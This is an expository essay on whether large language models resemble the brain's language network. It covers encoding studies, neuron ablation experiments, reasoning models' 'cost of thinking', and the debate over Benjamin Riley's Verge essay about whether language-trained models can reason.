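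The finding matters for Fedorenko's comparison because damage to the language network disrupts this ability, as it did in S.A. and G.S., the two men in the logic study. An LLM may still contain the information, since it can use word order to predict text, but it may have little influence on the numbers that researchers compare with the brain.

### Shared information and shared mechanism

A high score shows that an LLM's numbers contain information that also affects activity in the language network, but not that the two produce or use that information in the same way. Readings from a mercury thermometer and a digital one predict each other almost perfectly, even though the two work on different principles. The regression can also reach a high score using only a small part of the LLM's numbers.

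Schrimpf and colleagues interpreted the match as a sign that both systems are optimised to predict words. Antonello and Huth have proposed another explanation, which *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes as shared features without shared computational objectives. Learning to predict text may lead a model to represent features that any system handling language would need, such as word meanings and parts of speech. The training study fits this explanation better than Schrimpf's, because alignment stopped rising while prediction continued to improve.

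Researchers can go beyond correlations by changing a model and observing the effects. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) removed some of the brain alignment from three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about one billion parameters. They gave each model a second output for predicting people's brain scans. They then adjusted the model's parameters to make that prediction fail, while also training the model to keep predicting words. Control models went through the same procedure with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

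The altered models predicted words about as well as the controls but did worse on a collection of more than 200 language tests, especially those of meaning and grammar. Training a model to predict the scans better improved its test results. The evidence is weakest for GPT-2, the model closest to Fedorenko's comparison. With one set of scans, its drop in test performance narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). With the other, the results were inconsistent because the procedure removed less of the alignment.

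Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for language skill in these models. A more cautious reading is that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information needed for the tests. Removing a model's knowledge of word meanings would reduce both brain alignment and test performance, whatever the brain does with that knowledge. The shuffled controls are also weak, because shuffled scans give the procedure little real information to erase. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of information unrelated to the brain.

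In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Fedorenko and her co-authors say that the predictions indicate "at least some correspondence" between the representations of LLMs and those of the language network, but not a one-to-one correspondence. They note that LLMs also learn patterns outside human language ability, such as where a line of text will break. The evidence supports this fairly modest claim. When asked in 2025 whether we all have an LLM in our heads, Fedorenko answered "Pretty much", which goes further if it means that LLMs and the language network work in the same way.

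In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues suggested a more informative test, which would record responses to the sentences on which models' predictions differ most. Many models can score well on ordinary sentences for the same simple reasons, but this test would show which of them fail.

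## What the comparison implies about reasoning in AI

People have used the match between LLMs and the language network to argue about whether AI can reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. LLMs resemble the brain's language network.
2. The language network does not reason.
3. So an LLM's skill with language is no evidence that it can reason.

The encoding studies support a modest form of the first premise. The evidence from aphasia and brain scans, including the 2026 logic study, supports the second. Fedorenko calls the language network "a glorified parser" in an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025). The conclusion is sound, and it barely depends on the first premise, since Williams syndrome shows that people can speak fluently even when their reasoning is impaired. To find out whether a system can reason, researchers have to give it problems to solve.

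It does not follow that LLMs cannot reason, though some people draw that conclusion. The first premise, that an LLM contains something like the language network, leaves open what else it contains. A smartphone takes photographs much as a camera does, but it can also do arithmetic, which a camera cannot. The study of models during training suggested that LLMs do contain more, because they kept getting better at functional tasks after their match with the language network had stopped improving. The second premise is about human brains, in which the language network works alongside other systems that do the reasoning. The language network's limits need not apply to an artificial network that has to do everything itself.

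### The original case

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (preprint January 2023, journal version 2024), Mahowald, Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues judged LLMs "surprisingly good" at formal competence. They called functional competence "spotty" and wrote that it often required specialised fine-tuning or a connection to external modules.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" argues that a model that uses language as people do would have to master both formal and functional competence. It does not conclude that LLMs could never reason. Mastering both could require a model to develop separate mechanisms for each, as in the brain. Several groups have since looked inside models to test this.

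*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) raised an early objection that language and thought need not have developed separately, even if adults use different mechanisms for them. Similarly, if a trained model has separate mechanisms for reasoning, that would not show that it needed anything other than text to acquire them.

### How Fedorenko's view changed

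In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fedorenko discussed LLMs with the computational linguist Emily Bender on Brain Inspired's *BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko* (2022). She said that people who infer thought from fluent language are making an understandable mistake, since the speakers they meet normally do have thoughts. She said it seems "a little bit misguided" to expect language alone to produce a system that can think. She suggested treating existing LLMs as a "decent language module" and connecting them to separate systems for mathematics, social reasoning and other tasks. She offered this more as design advice than as a claim of impossibility, since she allowed that a model might get some of these abilities through language.

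Bender disagreed that LLMs were good enough to serve as the language module. In her view, they model patterns in strings of words, without any intention to communicate or connection to the world. She also saw little value in building a general intelligence and preferred specific tools, such as software that matches patients to clinical trials. Fedorenko replied that her interest was scientific, since such a system could help researchers study how the brain's language network passes information to the systems that reason.

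In *You Don't Need Words to Think*, an interview printed in Scientific American in March 2025, Evelina Fedorenko said that "GPT-2 and its successors" produce grammatical and meaningful sentences but are "not so good at thinking". She said this fits the idea that a language system does not think by itself.

The remark is true of GPT-2 but not of current models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fedorenko's laboratory, found that GPT-2 did no better than chance on its reasoning tasks. Six larger models averaged between 81 and 85 percent in each of four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Those six came out in 2024 and 2025 and none is a reasoning model, so the remark understated the ability of even some models of its own time, at least on short problems such as two-digit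 sums or how someone feels after losing a competition. Reasoning models have gone further, surpassing average human performance on medical social skills in a study by Alohali and colleagues (2025), which *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example.

In November 2025, Fedorenko publicly revised her view of what AI can do, but not her view of the brain. She told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that until recently she had been among those who expected neural networks that can reason to be "a long ways off". Then reasoning models appeared, and she said they "seem to do much better" at tasks such as solving mathematics problems and writing code. When she compared the language network to LLMs in Quanta Magazine the following month, she specified early LLMs.

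In a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), Fedorenko proposes using neural networks that are "starting to exhibit some reasoning abilities" to test ideas about how the language system interacts with systems of thought. She also suggests "neurosymbolic" models, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. This suggestion fits her description of human thought in Nautilus in November 2026, where she said the field's best guess is that much of our thinking resembles pieces of computer code rather than words or pictures.

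### The cost of thinking

Fedorenko's November 2025 statement accompanied the PNAS paper *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and three colleagues gave reasoning models and people the same problems and measured how much effort each problem took.

The researchers recorded people's response times to the millisecond. A model's response time depends largely on its hardware, so they counted the tokens each model produced while working towards an answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their training rewards them when the final answer is correct.

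There were seven types of problem. The researchers found a correlation at two levels:

- **Between problems of the same type:** the longer people took over a problem, the more tokens a model tended to produce.
- **Between types:** the types that took people longest also took the most tokens. Arithmetic was the cheapest for both. The most expensive was the ARC challenge, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out how one turns into the other and applies the rule to a new grid.

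Nobody had trained the models to resemble people in this way, and Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking". But the convergence is weak evidence that models and people use the same methods, because some problems require more steps than others however you solve them. Two quite different step-by-step methods could therefore produce the same ranking. De Varda and Fedorenko acknowledge that they do not yet know whether the models represent problems as the brain does.

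De Varda doubts that reasoning models think in language, though the tokens they generate are mostly words. He points out that this text often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He concludes that the real computation probably happens in an abstract, non-linguistic form, as he believes it does in people.

The errors show that the text is not a complete record of the computation, but they don't show that the text plays no part in it. A model takes its own earlier tokens as input when it generates new ones, and de Varda himself says that performance became much stronger once models could break problems into parts. The written steps could work like notes on paper, which help a person calculate even though the calculating happens in the head.

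Models that work without words are better evidence that reasoning does not need them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that reasoning in images or directly in a model's internal numbers beats written reasoning on several tasks. Xie and Alanwar recommend using language only for a model's input and output, as they think the brain does, but acknowledge that this would make the model's reasoning harder for people to audit.

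### Whether an LLM is only a language network

If an LLM contained only a language network, its success at reasoning would be hard to reconcile with Fedorenko's account of the brain. Researchers have looked for separate parts inside LLMs, starting with a method from her laboratory.

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues ran a functional localizer on 18 LLMs. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, then selected the units whose responses to sentences most exceeded their responses to nonwords. These units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code, as the brain's language network does. When the researchers used only a small number of units to predict brain activity, the selected units did better than random ones.

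The researchers then disabled the language units in ten of the models. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models all continued with "jumps over the lazy dog." With 1 percent of its units disabled, Mistral-7B instead produced "foxfool" followed by more "fool"s. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units left its answer unchanged. Disabling just the most language-selective 1 in 800 units clearly lowered scores on language tests.

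The search for reasoning units was less successful. A localizer based on the one for the brain's multiple demand network found units that mattered for difficult mathematics in only three of the ten models. A localizer based on the one for the theory of mind network found units that mattered for reasoning about beliefs in only four. The study also did not test whether a model without its language units could still do everything else, which would be the closest equivalent to studying aphasia. Martin Schrimpf, one of the researchers, said in a news article that it probably could (Petersen, 2025).

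In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found some separation between the two kinds of competence. But they grouped all functional tasks together, whereas the brain has different systems for different kinds of reasoning.

Han and colleagues, with Fedorenko as one of two senior authors, separated the kinds. They used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Their method has four steps:

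1. Write each problem in two versions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A language task might pair "the key" with "the keys", which need "is" and "are".
2. Give every artificial neuron in the model a score for how much it contributes to the difference.
3. Take the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task and see how far the sets overlap.
4. Disable the top neurons for one task, by replacing their activity with their activity on the other version, and measure accuracy on all the other tasks.

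The score for neuron *i* is

aᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are its activity on the two versions, and L is how strongly the model prefers the first version's answer to the second's. A neuron scores highly if its activity changes between the versions and the model's answer is sensitive to that change.

On average, tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of their top neurons, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas. The table shows how much accuracy fell, averaged over the six models, when Han and colleagues disabled each kind of neuron.

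| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks in the same area | Fall on tasks in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models with disabled language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned correctly. Disabling the physical reasoning neurons instead led models to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. Most of the important neurons were in the middle and later layers, and only the language neurons were also common in the early ones. This suggests that the models first interpret a sentence and then reason about it, which resembles the exportation that Fedorenko and her colleagues propose for the brain.

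GPT-2 had only a broad division between language and everything else, without separate groups of neurons for the three kinds of reasoning. This supports Fedorenko's choice to compare the language network with early LLMs. The six later models seem to contain counterparts to several brain systems, though they learned mostly by predicting text.

However, the method finds a narrow set of language neurons. Much of what a model needs to read a problem is the same for both versions, so it cancels out in the subtraction. The neurons that remain are those that, for example, distinguish a singular from a plural. Disabling them impairs a model much less than severe aphasia impairs a person, and the models could presumably still understand the questions. The match with the brain is also partly assumed, because Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks based on general knowledge of those networks,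 and many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner.

Sourati and colleagues made six "expert" versions of each of three LLMs, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content, and one for reasoning. Some were fine-tuned on relevant text, and others were only instructed to focus on their subject. The researchers then fitted encoding models to existing brain scans of 62 people who had listened to stories or read short passages, and ranked the six experts by how well they predicted activity in each brain region.

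Experts tended to rank higher in the regions associated with their own subject, most of which lie outside the language network. The average ranking was better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significantly better in 12. Control versions trained on pirate English, or told to be experts in subjects like typewriter restoration, did not show this pattern. An instruction worked about as well as fine-tuning, so the relevant information must already have been in the models.

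The effect is very small. Averaged over all 62 people, an expert's correlation with activity in its own region was about 0.001 higher than the other experts', and specialisation barely changed overall accuracy. The result also concerns content more than reasoning, because a region that responds to stories about people will be easier to predict from a model that emphasises information about people, whether or not the model reasons about them as the region does. Han and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence that LLMs contain mechanisms for reasoning, because disabling those mechanisms changed the models' answers.

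### The Verge essay and what text contains

In the same month that Fedorenko revised her view of AI, Benjamin Riley argued in The Verge that LLMs will not become intelligent. His essay, "Large Language Mistake", drew on the 2024 paper by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes Riley as writing that human thinking is "largely independent of human language", and that there is little reason to expect better models of language to match or surpass human intelligence.

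In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply to Riley's essay, the blogger rollofthedice2 writes that Riley reported praise from the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and that a federal district court cited the essay within days.

Riley argued that a person who loses language can still think, but that an LLM without language would have "literally nothing" left. An LLM that had never been trained on any text would indeed know nothing, but that does not settle how a trained model works. Han and colleagues' models kept nearly all their reasoning ability after losing their most important language neurons. Riley also treats LLMs only as models of language, although reasoning models have further training that rewards correct answers.

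The blogger's main reply is that separate brain systems can still carry related information. The 2024 paper says that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection must share some structure with what it reflects. People write down proofs, plans, explanations and arguments, so a system that learns from text may recover some of the reasoning behind them. Fedorenko told Bender something similar in 2022. She noted that people blind from birth know a great deal about how colours relate to one another, and suggested that much of this information is present in language.

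This shows only that a model could learn to reason from text. The evidence on whether any model has done so comes from how models perform on problems and what happens when researchers disable parts of them.

Riley answered such critics by pointing to tacit knowledge, things we can do but cannot easily explain, such as riding a bicycle. He also stated his position more narrowly, saying that scaling up linguistic data will not be enough to produce all-knowing robots. That claim is easier to defend, but it concerns the limits of text as a source of knowledge, so separate brain systems for language and thought are not evidence for or against it.

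Xie and Alanwar describe the opposing positions on those limits. Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Steven Piantadosi, Fedorenko's co-author on the 2024 paper, and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, so a model can learn important parts of it from text. Xie and Alanwar themselves think that text records how concepts relate but not what people perceive. They cite evidence that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about animals' appearance, except for colour.

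If they are right, models should learn mathematics and logic from text better than subjects that depend on the senses, because mathematics and logic consist mostly of relations. De Varda and Fedorenko still want to find out whether reasoning models can solve harder problems, which require knowledge of the world that the training text doesn't spell out.
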